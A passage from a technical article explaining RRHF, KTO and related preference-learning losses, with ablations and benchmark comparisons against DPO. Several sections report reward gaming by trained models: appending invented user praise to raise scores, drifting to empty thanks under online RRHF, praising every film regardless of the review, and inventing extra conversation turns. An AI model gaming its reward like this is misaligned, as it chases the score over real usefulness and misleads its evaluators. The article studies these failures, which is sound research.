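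The model no longer matches the best candidates in the last two rows, where it scores 0.19 and then 0.29 lower. Part of the reason is that Yuan and colleagues scored the two columns differently. Some of their models had learned to follow an answer with an invented exchange in which the user praises it, which raised their reward scores. Yuan and colleagues cut these additions from the test responses but not from the training candidates. They write that without the cut, the models' scores again come close to the best candidates'. So the later models were still imitating the top-scoring responses, but some of those responses scored well because of the invented praise.

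### What the worse responses add

In a run that used ordinary beam search, most of RRHF's gain came from comparisons with worse responses, as it did in SLiC-HF. When Yuan and colleagues removed the ranking loss from that run, leaving only SFT on the best candidate, the average reward fell from −1.03 to −1.14, close to the −1.18 of Alpaca before RRHF training.

Training on the comparisons also shifted the model's probabilities towards the responses people preferred. After RRHF, the human-chosen response had the higher length-normalised log-probability in 61.8% of test pairs. The figure was 45.1% for plain Alpaca, which is worse than guessing, and 46.0% after PPO, even though PPO raised the reward by a similar amount.

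The ranking loss helped much less in a recent retest. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on long sums of large numbers, using a variant of RRHF that gives more weight to pairs with a wide gap in score. The model produced eight solutions to each problem and then judged them against one another. On hard problems, adding the ranking loss to SFT on the best solution improved accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. Ranking weights of 0.5 or more made results worse, although the original RRHF uses a weight of 1.

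Removing the SFT term cut accuracy from 39.75% to 6.69%, below the untrained model's 10.63%. The ranking loss depends only on how probable responses are relative to each other, so a model can satisfy it by making bad responses less probable without making good ones more probable. Removing the hinge, which let the loss widen every gap without limit, lowered accuracy by about 3 points. This mildly supports RRHF's choice to stop widening a gap once the two responses are in the right order. The extra weight for wide gaps made almost no difference, so RRHF may lose little by ignoring the size of the scores.

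The two ablations may disagree because the judges differed. A small model is an unreliable judge of its own arithmetic, and Hiss and colleagues leave open whether a better judge would make the ranking loss more useful. Bad rankings can lower accuracy. On GSM8K, the model's judgments tended to contradict a stronger judge's, and training on them with the RRHF variant cut accuracy from 67.8% to 55.4%. Random rankings cut it only to 64.6%. Training with DPO on the same judgments raised accuracy slightly, to 69.3%. Hiss and colleagues suggest that bad rankings hurt RRHF more because it fits the whole ranking, while their DPO runs used only the best and worst solutions.

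### Refreshed samples and reward gaming

As the model improves, RRHF's candidate responses become less representative of what it would now write. One remedy is to sample new candidates from the model after each round of training and train again. This raised the average reward from −1.02 to −0.96 and then −0.94. In 100 comparisons between the first- and second-round models, human raters preferred the second in 10 and called the other 90 ties.

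Yuan and colleagues also ran RRHF online, updating the sampling model every 32 training steps. The average reward rose to 0.34, far above anything else they tried, but the responses became friendly but empty thanks and offers of further help. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, rose from about 15 to 64. Subtracting a small KL penalty from the reward lowered the average to −0.86, still better than PPO, and perplexity to about 20. However, the penalty requires a reference model and a coefficient to tune, which RRHF was meant to avoid.

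Perplexity does not always reveal that a model is gaming its reward. In a smaller experiment, GPT-2 had to complete film reviews, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive completions. Online RRHF without a KL penalty scored 0.990, against 0.796 for PPO, with no rise in perplexity. The model had learned to call the film great and recommend it to everyone, whatever the review had said so far. One such completion directly followed a complaint about how awful a character was.

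### Wombat

For a more realistic test, Yuan and colleagues built a chatbot called Wombat, which Alibaba DAMO Academy and Tsinghua University (2023) released on 13 April that year. They took the 52,000 prompts used to train Alpaca and collected five responses to each: two from ChatGPT and one each from text-davinci-003 (an earlier OpenAI model), LLaMA and Alpaca. ChatGPT rated every response from 1 to 5 on relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, and they ranked the responses by total score. About 46,000 prompts yielded usable scores.

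On 80 test questions, Wombat scored 616 points to Alpaca's 567. In a fairer comparison, it also beat a version of Alpaca fine-tuned on ChatGPT's responses, by 612 to 574. This suggests that ranking helped beyond the benefit of learning from ChatGPT, though Wombat also trained on more responses per prompt. Wombat lost to ChatGPT by 548 to 669, which Yuan and colleagues attribute mainly to weaker logical reasoning. One of their sample outputs from Wombat places wombats in New Zealand, where there are none in the wild. In another, the model is told to teach a child 6 + 7 without giving the answer, but gives it in the first two sentences.

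### What came after

Developers soon adapted the idea to code. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024), PanGu-Coder2 used a method inspired by RRHF that ranks responses by test results and feedback from a teacher model. The model solved 62.2% of the problems in the HumanEval benchmark on the first attempt.

Other researchers kept the ranked lists but replaced the loss. A common choice is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole rankings:

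$$P(y_1\succ\dots\succ y_k\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{k-1}\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k}e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

The first factor is the probability of picking the best response from the full list, the second is the probability of picking the runner-up from the rest, and so on. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) notes that replacing r with DPO's implicit reward gives a direct training objective. Like DPO's loss, this objective keeps widening the reward gaps between responses after their order is right. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* introduced PRO, which contrasts the best response with all the others, then repeats this for each next-best response and those ranked below it. LiPO, as *Follow the Winners* (2026) describes it, instead weights each pair by how much it contributes to a measure of ranking quality.

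These successors have largely displaced RRHF, even as a baseline. *RLPO* (2026), which ranks product reviews, compares its method with SFT, DPO, PRO and LiPO but not RRHF. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the Wombat weights date from April 2023 and have single-digit download counts. Researchers still occasionally use a modified form of the loss, as Hiss and colleagues do. Rankings can also serve methods that don't train on them directly. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026) protects people's privacy by keeping their full rankings local and releasing only a label for each individual response, the form of data KTO needs.

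## How does KTO learn from single good or bad labels?

KTO trains on single responses labelled good or bad, so it can't compare two responses to the same prompt the way SLiC-HF, RRHF and DPO do. Instead, it measures each response against a reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues took this idea from prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people judge uncertain gains and losses.

### Prospect theory's value function

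According to Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, such as the money they have now. The further an outcome already is from that point, the less an extra dollar matters, which is called diminishing sensitivity. Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size, which is loss aversion. A single formula covers all of this:

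$$d=z-z_0,\qquad v=\begin{cases}d^{\,\alpha} & \text{for gains, } d\ge 0\\ -\lambda\,|d|^{\,\alpha} & \text{for losses, } d<0\end{cases}$$

Here d is how far the outcome z lies above the reference point $z_0$ (negative if it lies below), α sets how quickly sensitivity fades, and λ sets how much more a loss counts than a gain. To estimate α and λ, Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to choose repeatedly between a gamble and various sure amounts of money. The median estimates were 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ.

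With these values, gaining \$100 is worth 57.5 units and gaining \$200 is worth 105.9, so the second hundred adds less than the first. Losing \$100 is worth −129.5. The students' choices fit this pattern. They would accept a coin flip that might lose them \$100 only if they could win about \$202.

Prospect theory also describes how people distort probabilities, for instance by giving too much weight to rare events. KTO leaves this out because someone reading a model's answer doesn't see the probabilities of all the answers it could have given.

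### From money to log-probabilities

In KTO, the implicit reward takes the place of money:

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is DPO's implicit reward without the factor β, which KTO applies later. A response has a positive reward if the policy gives it a higher probability than the reference model does.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also replaced the power function with the logistic function σ, because the exponent made training numerically unstable. One likely source of trouble is that the power function's slope becomes infinite at the reference point, which is where every response starts when the policy is still a copy of the reference model. The logistic function has a similar shape, flattening out on both sides, but its slope is finite everywhere. The value of a response is then

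$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big]$$

where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for a good (desirable) response and $\lambda_U$ for a bad (undesirable) one. The constant $\lambda_y$ only keeps the loss from going below zero and has no effect on training.

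Suppose that β is 0.1, both weights are 1, the reference point is 2 nats and a response has a reward of 12. If the response is labeled good, its value is σ(1), or 0.73, and its loss is 0.27. If it is labeled bad, its value is 0.27 and its loss is 0.73. The policy can lower the loss by making the response more probable if the label is good and less probable if it is bad.

The two weights differ slightly from the λ of prospect theory, which applies to any outcome below the reference point. In KTO, the weight depends on the label, so a good response keeps the weight $\lambda_D$ even when its reward is below the reference point. Both weights are 1 by default, so KTO as people usually run it has no loss aversion.

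### Why extreme examples hardly count

The gradient of the loss for one example is

$$\nabla\ell=\mp\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x),\qquad z=r(x,y)-z_0$$

with a minus sign for good responses and a plus sign for bad ones. Training moves against the gradient, so it always raises the log-probability of a good response and lowers that of a bad one. The label alone decides the direction. The distance from the reference point decides how hard the loss pushes.

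The factor σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)) is largest at the reference point, where it equals 0.25. With β at 0.1, it falls to 0.20 when the reward is 10 nats from that point in either direction, to 0.045 at 30 nats and to 0.007 at 50 nats. Small changes per token can produce these distances because the reward adds up over tokens. The reward of a 500-token answer moves by 50 nats if the log-probability of each token changes by 0.1 on average.

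KTO largely stops training on a good response once it is far more probable than before, which makes sense, and DPO does much the same with a pair in the right order. But if a good response has become far less probable, KTO almost ignores it, whereas DPO gives a badly misordered pair nearly its full weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues see KTO's behavior as protection against noise, since the label may be wrong when the policy makes a supposedly good response much less probable.

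This protection may also make KTO underfit a complicated but clean dataset, because the loss treats correct labels that are hard to learn the same way as wrong ones. In that case, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest more passes through the data and a lower β, which widens the range of rewards over which examples still affect training. Their formal result that an example's gradient goes to zero as its reward goes to plus or minus infinity requires the gradient of the example's log-probability to stay bounded.

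### Estimating the reference point

KTO defines $z_0$ as the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average implicit reward of responses sampled from the policy. A response counts as a gain if the policy has raised its probability by more than this average. DPO uses the reward of the rejected response as the reference point instead of $z_0$.

Computing the average properly would mean sampling from the policy at every step, as RLHF does. KTO instead reuses the responses it already has. Take a batch of four prompts with one response each. The trainer shifts the responses by one place, so that prompt 1 gets response 2, prompt 2 gets response 3, prompt 3 gets response 4 and prompt 4 gets response 1. It then computes the log-ratio between policy and reference model for each mismatched pair, takes the average and replaces a negative average with zero:

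$$\hat z_0=\max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi(y_{j}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{j}\mid x_i)}\right),\qquad j=(i \bmod m)+1$$

If the four log-ratios are 3.0, −1.0, 2.5 and 0.5, the estimate is their average, 1.25, and all four examples in the batch share it. If the average were −0.4, the estimate would be 0.

The correctly matched pairs would give a poor estimate because their rewards tend to be unusually high or low. People or models chose those responses as especially good or bad, and training directly raises or lowers their probability.

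The mismatched pairs also give a biased estimate, because the KL divergence is an average over what the policy writes, and the policy would hardly ever answer a question about tax with a pasta recipe. The estimate can be too low if the policy learns to avoid certain bad responses whatever the prompt. Replacing negative averages with zero raises the estimate but makes it less noisy, and a true KL divergence is never negative.

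*PIPA* (2025) notes that the mismatched pairs also require an additional pass through the models, which slows training. *KTO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for the KTO tool in its TRL library, warns that small batches give a poor estimate even if the trainer combines many of them before each update.

KTO treats $\hat z_0$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this to make training more stable. If the gradient also passed through $\hat z_0$, the policy could lower the loss on a good response by making the mismatched answers less probable, and on a bad response by making them more probable. It would then be training on prompts paired with unrelated answers.

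Because no gradient flows through $\hat z_0$, the reference point only changes how much weight each example gets, and the loss doesn't directly encourage the policy to keep the KL term low. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that if the policy bluntly raises the probability of a good response, the KL term rises too and the policy makes no progress, so it has to learn what exactly makes the response good. But if a good response and unrelated answers have all become 15 nats more probable, the two increases cancel out in the loss, and KTO keeps raising the good response's probability at full strength.

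If the reference model has already had SFT on the same good responses, the estimate quickly drops to about zero, so the trainer can fix it at zero and skip the additional pass. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different reference point, halfway between the average rewards of the good and bad responses, which needs no mismatched pairs.

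### Labels and weights

The labels can come from anything that sorts responses into two groups. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the KTO loss to labels obtained by running code. *ToolRec* (2026) uses a weighted form of KTO to train an assistant that suggests queries to phone users, because collecting two rated suggestions for the same input is impractical in a live product. If people give scores instead, the simplest approach is to set a threshold between good and bad and give more weight to extreme scores.

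Such data is often lopsided. Ethayarajh and colleagues correct for this with the weights. With $n_D$ good and $n_U$ bad examples, they recommend choosing the weights so that

$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac{3}{2}$$

With 1,000 good examples and 10,000 bad ones, $\lambda_U$ could stay at 1 while $\lambda_D$ is between 10 and 15. This range comes from experiments. The best ratio of total weight on good examples to total weight on bad ones was 4:3 on a mixture of three human-feedback datasets and 1:1 on UltraFeedback.

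The rule gives more weight to good examples, the opposite of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues suspect this is because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones. For a task such as preventing toxic output, they suggest giving more weight to bad examples.

### KTO against DPO

The current version of the KTO paper revises the proofs and adds a few experiments but keeps the results from the published 2024 version. The broadest comparison used four Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and three Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained them on a mixture of Anthropic HH, OpenAssistant (conversations written and ranked by volunteers) and SHP (preferences between human-written Reddit replies). They used the preference pairs directly for DPO, and for KTO they split each pair and labelled the chosen response good and the rejected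 one bad. GPT-4 then judged whether each model's answer was better than the response that SFT would have used as its target.

KTO did about as well as DPO at every model size when both were applied after SFT. Without SFT, KTO did better on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7B and 30B. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models.

KTO's parity with DPO after SFT is less impressive for models of up to 7 billion parameters, because in earlier tests at those sizes, none of the preference methods, including DPO, improved much on SFT alone. KTO's clearest wins over DPO also came without SFT, whereas people normally use DPO after SFT.

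The largest gaps appeared in a second experiment, where each method trained Zephyr-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, for one pass through UltraFeedback. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and TydiQA tests question answering in many languages.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval | MMLU | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
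| Zephyr-SFT, no further training | 39.0 | 46.3 | 30.1 | 57.2 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 30.1 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| ORPO | 36.5 | 47.5 | 29.5 | 57.1 | 38.5 | 5.0 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 | 58.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 30.7 | 58.0 | 37.7 | 11.6 |

KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K and by 8.5 on BBH. It did worse than the other methods on TydiQA, and the differences on HumanEval and MMLU were small.

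All the GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests that the test used only 200 problems. If so, KTO's lead over DPO is about 2.7 standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences among SFT, DPO and ORPO could easily be noise.

### Less data, and mostly bad examples

KTO might have benefited from taking its examples from pairs, since every good response had a bad counterpart in the data. To test this, Ethayarajh and colleagues used only one response per prompt. As the table shows, KTO kept most of its lead on UltraFeedback with half as many responses.

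All the experiments used batches of 32. If that means 32 pairs for DPO and 32 single responses for KTO, then KTO made twice as many updates in one pass through the same pairs, which could explain part of its advantage. *Humanline* (2025) avoids this problem by doubling KTO's batch size. In the run with one response per prompt, both methods would have made the same number of updates, and KTO still scored 50.0 on GSM8K against DPO's 40.0.

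"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" repeated the test with Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, where keeping one response per prompt removed 72% of the data. With GPT-4 as the judge, KTO beat the SFT target in 63.1% of cases, against 65.2% for KTO with all the data and 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so KTO with one response per prompt was roughly level with DPO despite using much less data.

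The KTO paper also reports a harsher test, which randomly discarded up to 90% of the good examples before training Llama-7B, leaving one good example for every ten bad ones. With $\lambda_D$ set to 13.33 to compensate, KTO still beat DPO trained on the full dataset. DPO was a fairly weak baseline here, because it had barely improved a model of this size. Weighting can't recover the variety of the discarded examples, even if it restores the balance between good and bad ones.

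The bad examples matter. In a separate experiment with only good examples, KTO averaged 31.1 across the six benchmarks, close to the 29.7 for SFT on the same data.

### Skipping supervised fine-tuning

Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO. No other method in the comparison worked about as well without SFT as with it. Without SFT, models trained with DPO gave much longer answers and tended to ramble and invent whole conversations, while models trained with KTO kept their answers at roughly the same length.

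SFT did not always prevent this in models trained with DPO. In one published sample, a user asks a Llama-30B model for shows like *Breaking Bad*. The version trained with SFT and DPO recommends shows with asterisks in place of names, then writes several more user questions and answers them. The version trained with SFT and KTO names three real shows and stops.

With a newer model, Llama-3 8B, skipping SFT seems to involve a small trade-off. KTO alone scored 57.9 on GSM8K, against 60.2 with SFT first, but its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was slightly higher, at 11.3% against 10.6%. The two runs used different values of β, so SFT may not explain all of the differences.

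### How fair was the comparison?

Every method in the main experiments used DPO's default learning rate and optimiser. This seems to have held KTO back, because Ethayarajh and colleagues report that its best learning rate is usually two to ten times DPO's. The defaults may not have been the best settings for DPO on each model and dataset either, so the results don't show how well a carefully tuned DPO would have done. The comparison is less fair to ORPO, which is meant to replace SFT but here started from a model already trained with it.

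GPT-4 judged most of the open-ended answers, and a method can score well by matching GPT-4's preferences. The GSM8K result doesn't depend on a judge. Ethayarajh and colleagues also ran a human evaluation of the Mistral 7B models from the OpenAssistant experiment. They sampled 256 prompts and skipped those that needed specialist knowledge, such as coding questions, which left 214 comparisons per method. Annotators chose between the model's answer and the SFT target.

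| Judge | KTO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 72.9% ± 5.3 | 62.1% ± 5.7 |
| GPT-4 | 65.2% ± 3.6 | 60.0% ± 3.7 |

The human annotators favoured KTO by a wider margin than GPT-4 did, and only the humans' margin was statistically significant. KTO's lead is therefore probably not due to a bias in GPT-4's judgments, at least for this model and dataset. Individual human judgments matched GPT-4's about two-thirds of the time.

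Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that splitting preference pairs into good and bad labels is crude. A rejected response may be acceptable and only slightly worse than the chosen one, yet KTO trains the model to avoid it. If both responses are poor, KTO still trains the model to write one of them. This probably hurt KTO in the comparison with DPO, which requires only that one response be better than the other.

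Others have tried to soften the labels. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) adapts KTO to image generators and counts an image as good if people preferred it at least once. *ToolRec* gives an unclicked suggestion a large negative weight only if the user's behaviour and a separate measure of the suggestion's usefulness both indicate that it was bad. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write like a particular user, with that user's texts as good examples and other people's as bad ones. On its own, this would also penalise everything that competent writers have in common, so the method subtracts an estimate of the overlap from the loss on the bad examples.

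Split pairs are also more balanced than real feedback, because every prompt appears once with a good response and once with a bad one. A chatbot that writes well but codes badly would get its thumbs-up mostly on writing prompts and its thumbs-down mostly on coding prompts. Discarding responses at random doesn't create this imbalance. When Jung and colleagues built three datasets with this imbalance, KTO failed to improve a 1.6-billion-parameter model on two of them. They suspect that KTO needs a stronger base model to handle such data.

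## Does prospect theory explain why KTO works?

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that DPO and PPO, like KTO, owe part of their success to loss functions that resemble prospect theory's account of how people value gains and losses. Their experiments show that the shape of the loss function matters. But this effect also has statistical explanations, and none of the experiments measured how people value text.

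### What counts as a human-aware loss

Ethayarajh and colleagues call these losses human-aware losses, or HALOs. The name imitates "hardware-aware" methods, which programmers design around the limits of their machines, and doesn't imply that a loss understands people. A loss is a HALO if one can write it as

$$f=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[a_{x,y}\,v_{x,y}\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}[r(x,y')]\big)\Big]+C$$

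Here r is the implicit reward, which may include a scaling factor such as β. Q is a distribution over responses, and the average reward under Q is the reference point. The value function v must be non-decreasing. The weight a can't be zero, and its sign determines whether training raises or lowers the value of the response. C is a constant that depends only on the data.

In DPO, v is log σ, a is −1 and Q contains only the rejected response. PPO's clipped loss is harder to fit to the definition, but it qualifies token by token within a single round of updates, with the sampling policy as the reference model and the advantages fixed. The value of a token is then its probability ratio, capped at 1 + ε if the advantage is positive and with a floor of 1 − ε if it is negative. PPO has no obvious reference point, so the proof uses a mixture of the policy and the reference model that makes the average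 reward zero.

SLiC-HF is not a HALO. When the policy and the reference model are identical, every implicit reward is zero, so a HALO must give the same loss whatever that model is. DPO's loss is then always log 2, about 0.69. SLiC-HF's hinge term, with its margin of 1, is 3 for a model that favours the rejected response by 2 nats and 0 for a model that favours the chosen one by 1 nat. RRHF and ORPO also fail this test, because their losses contain no reference model.

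The definition of a HALO doesn't require loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity, and even a straight line qualifies as a value function. SLiC-HF's hinge loss also meets the definition once it has a reference model, and adding one closed most of the gap to DPO in the retest by Liu and colleagues. Much of the benefit of being a HALO may therefore come from having a reference model, which also serves the more ordinary purpose of limiting how far the policy drifts.

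### The test on seven models

To see whether HALOs work better, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared two HALOs, DPO and an offline form of PPO, with two non-HALOs, SLiC and conditional SFT. Conditional SFT adds a "good" or "bad" marker to each training example, then gives the trained model the "good" marker to elicit good answers. They used the same models, data and GPT-4 judge as in the broad comparison of KTO with DPO.

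The HALOs did at least as well as the other methods at every size, but the differences were statistically significant only for the two largest of the seven models, Llama-13B and Llama-30B. Only these two models, and only when trained with a HALO, won at least half of their comparisons with the SFT targets.

This is limited support for the theory. With two methods on each side, the test can't separate the effect of being a HALO from the effects of other differences between the methods. It also used a simplified form of SLiC, with training settings taken from DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves write that it is hard to say whether being a HALO is useful.

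More surprisingly, offline PPO, with its fixed rewards of +1 and −1, matched DPO on every model except Llama-30B, where it fell well behind. This suggests that if the loss limits and weights its updates well, a learned reward matters less than people had assumed. The result also encouraged the team to look for a better loss that needs only good and bad labels, which became KTO.

DPO was a weak baseline for models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the informative matches are those with Pythia-12B and Llama-13B. Offline PPO also needed several adjustments. Each token's probability ratio could range from 0.25 to 4 before clipping, instead of the usual 0.8 to 1.2. It also used a larger value network, whose gradients did not reach the policy, and a KL penalty, which the proof about PPO's clipped loss doesn't cover. Training was still sensitive to hyperparameters and sometimes unstable.

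### Which parts of KTO matter

A more direct test is to change one part of KTO at a time. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this with Zephyr-SFT on UltraFeedback.

| Loss | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| Reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| Uniform distribution as reference model, $\lambda_D$ = 1.75 | 47.5 | 51.6 | 9.7 |
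| Concave value function (log σ) | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| Identity value function (a straight line) | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |
| DPO, for comparison | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |

Fixing the reference point at zero lowered scores by about 4 points on both reasoning tests, GSM8K and BBH. If the GSM8K test used only 200 problems, as seems likely from the scores, the drop there is smaller than one standard error. The similar drop on BBH makes a small real effect more likely.

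The shape of the value function mattered more. KTO's standard function levels off in both directions. The concave version uses log σ, as DPO does. This function keeps falling at a steady rate for losses, so training pushes hardest on the examples the model gets most wrong. With this change, KTO's scores came within 3 points of DPO's on all three tests. This suggests that most of KTO's lead in this experiment came from the levelling off rather than from scoring each response separately.

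The identity function never levels off, so the loss pushes on every example with constant strength, however far the policy has already moved. Nothing stops the policy from making bad responses ever less probable, which probably explains the collapse on BBH. This version is still a HALO, so meeting the definition doesn't guarantee a good loss.

Loss aversion did not help. In the following runs, the weight on bad examples, $\lambda_U$, was 1 throughout.

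| $\lambda_D$, the weight on good examples | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 (default) | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment typically gave losses 2.25 times the weight of gains. The nearest setting in these runs, 0.50, made bad examples count twice as much as good ones and cut the BBH score by 22 points. Standard KTO has no loss aversion, and these results give no reason to add it.

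DPO is more loss-averse than KTO. Moving one unit down from the reference point changes DPO's log σ by 0.62, while moving one unit up changes it by 0.38. KTO's σ changes by 0.23 in either direction. KTO therefore has the diminishing sensitivity that people showed in the experiments, but not their loss aversion. DPO has some of that loss aversion, yet KTO scored better on most of these benchmarks.

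None of these results test whether KTO's value function describes people. GSM8K and BBH have fixed correct answers, so they measure what a model has learned rather than how much people like its answers. The human evaluation compared only standard KTO with DPO. Prospect theory also concerns outcomes that people can perceive, such as money, but someone reading a chatbot's answer can't tell how much more probable it is under the model than under a frozen copy. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that people's value function for text is "almost certainly different" from the one for monetary gambles. A follow-up paper, *Humanline*, extends the analogy to perceived probabilities, again assuming that the curves for money also apply to text.

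### Comparisons don't show how good an answer is

Ethayarajh and colleagues also offer two theorems to explain why KTO might beat DPO. One shows that people's preferences between answers don't determine how much they value each answer.

Suppose two answers have true rewards of 1 and 3, the reference point is 2 and β is 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer the better answer 88% of the time. KTO's value function gives the answers values of 0.27 (a loss) and 0.73 (a gain). If both rewards rise by 5 and the reference point stays at 2, people still prefer the better answer 88% of the time, because the difference between the rewards hasn't changed. But both values are now above 0.98. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether people chose between a poor and a decent answer or between two excellent ones.

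The proof assumes that the reference point stays fixed when the rewards rise. If it were the average reward of answers to the same prompt, it would rise with them, and the values would stay the same.

The theorem is a good argument for collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can carry information that comparisons lack. It does little to explain KTO's results against DPO, because the labels in those experiments came from splitting preference pairs. A "good" label meant only that a response was preferred to another, so KTO's data held no more information about absolute quality than DPO's did. This also weakens Ethayarajh and colleagues' suggestion that the theorem may help explain KTO's wider lead in the human evaluation, since the models in that evaluation were also trained on split pairs.

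### When people disagree about the same pair

The other theorem concerns contradictory preferences. Suppose that a share p of people, more than half, prefer answer A to answer B, and the rest prefer B. The best possible policy under DPO's loss satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}$$

With a 60/40 split and β at 0.1, the first factor is 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. If B is 100 times as probable as A under the reference model, it is still about 1.7 times as probable under the best DPO policy, even though most people prefer A. The minority's answer remains the more probable one whenever the reference model makes it more than about 58 times as probable as the majority's, a log-probability gap of about 4 nats.

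KTO has no such stopping point. If its two weights are equal, the 60% of A's labels that are "good" outweigh the 40% that are "bad", so the net effect is always to raise A relative to B, though this effect weakens with distance from the reference point.

The theorem compares DPO's final optimum with the direction of a single KTO update, which makes the two methods look more different than they are. DPO also starts by moving towards A, and it stops only when the ratio of A's probability to B's has grown 58-fold. DPO is designed to stop there because β sets how much evidence is needed to override the reference model, and a 60/40 split is weak evidence. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that RLHF with a KL penalty has the same optimum.

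How often the reference model outweighs the majority's preference depends mainly on how divided people are. A gap of 4 nats is small for whole responses. An average difference of 0.04 nats per token over 100 tokens can produce it, as can a few extra tokens in the majority's answer. The condition is therefore probably common for close splits, but the threshold rises quickly with agreement, to 11 nats for a 75/25 split and 22 nats for a 90/10 split.

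Chen and colleagues estimated the overall frequency using answer pairs that several people had judged. For four models and a range of values of β, they calculated how often a perfectly trained policy would give the majority's answer the higher probability. For three of the models, the median was 99% of pairs, and the figure at the least favourable β was at least 90%. For Gemma 7B, the figures were 93% and 67%. DPO's optimum therefore gives the minority's answer the higher probability on perhaps 1% to 10% of pairs in most cases, and on up to a third in the worst case. The true share may be somewhat higher, because a few raters can agree by chance and the calculation treats unanimous pairs as nearly certain.

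Actual training falls far short of this optimum. The four trained models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in only 40% to 42% of pairs, or 53% to 54% after adjusting for length. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic HH, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs by the time its validation loss was lowest. Correcting more pairs would not necessarily have helped, since late in training the model ordered more pairs correctly while its win rate fell. DPO's performance in practice therefore seems to be limited mostly by something other than the location of its optimum.

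The theorem also doesn't fit KTO's best results well. KTO led DPO by the most on UltraFeedback, where the preferences come from GPT-4's ratings rather than from several people who disagree about the same pair. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that such feedback can still be noisy and inconsistent, but in that case the theorem applies only by analogy.

A 51/49 split in preferences pushes a model trained with KTO in the same direction as a 90/10 split, only more weakly. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that always following the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness and could make people's preferences more alike if such models became widespread.

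### Explanations without psychology

Jung and colleagues' explanation of learning from good and bad labels doesn't use a model of human value. They treat the policy as a binary classifier that uses the implicit reward r to predict whether a response is good. Its cross-entropy loss is −log σ(r − δ) for a good response and −log σ(δ − r) for a bad one, where δ is the threshold between them. They prove that the sum of these two losses is always greater than DPO's loss on the same pair. Minimizing the classifier's loss therefore pushes DPO's loss down too, even though the classifier never compares two responses.

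Suppose the chosen response has a reward of 3 and the rejected one a reward of 1, with β already included. DPO's loss is 0.13. With the threshold at zero, the classifier's loss is 1.36, mostly because it misclassifies the rejected response as good. Moving the threshold to 2, halfway between the rewards, cuts the loss to 0.63. On this reading, KTO's reference point is a classifier's threshold, and it helps because the difference between the rewards matters and their level doesn't.

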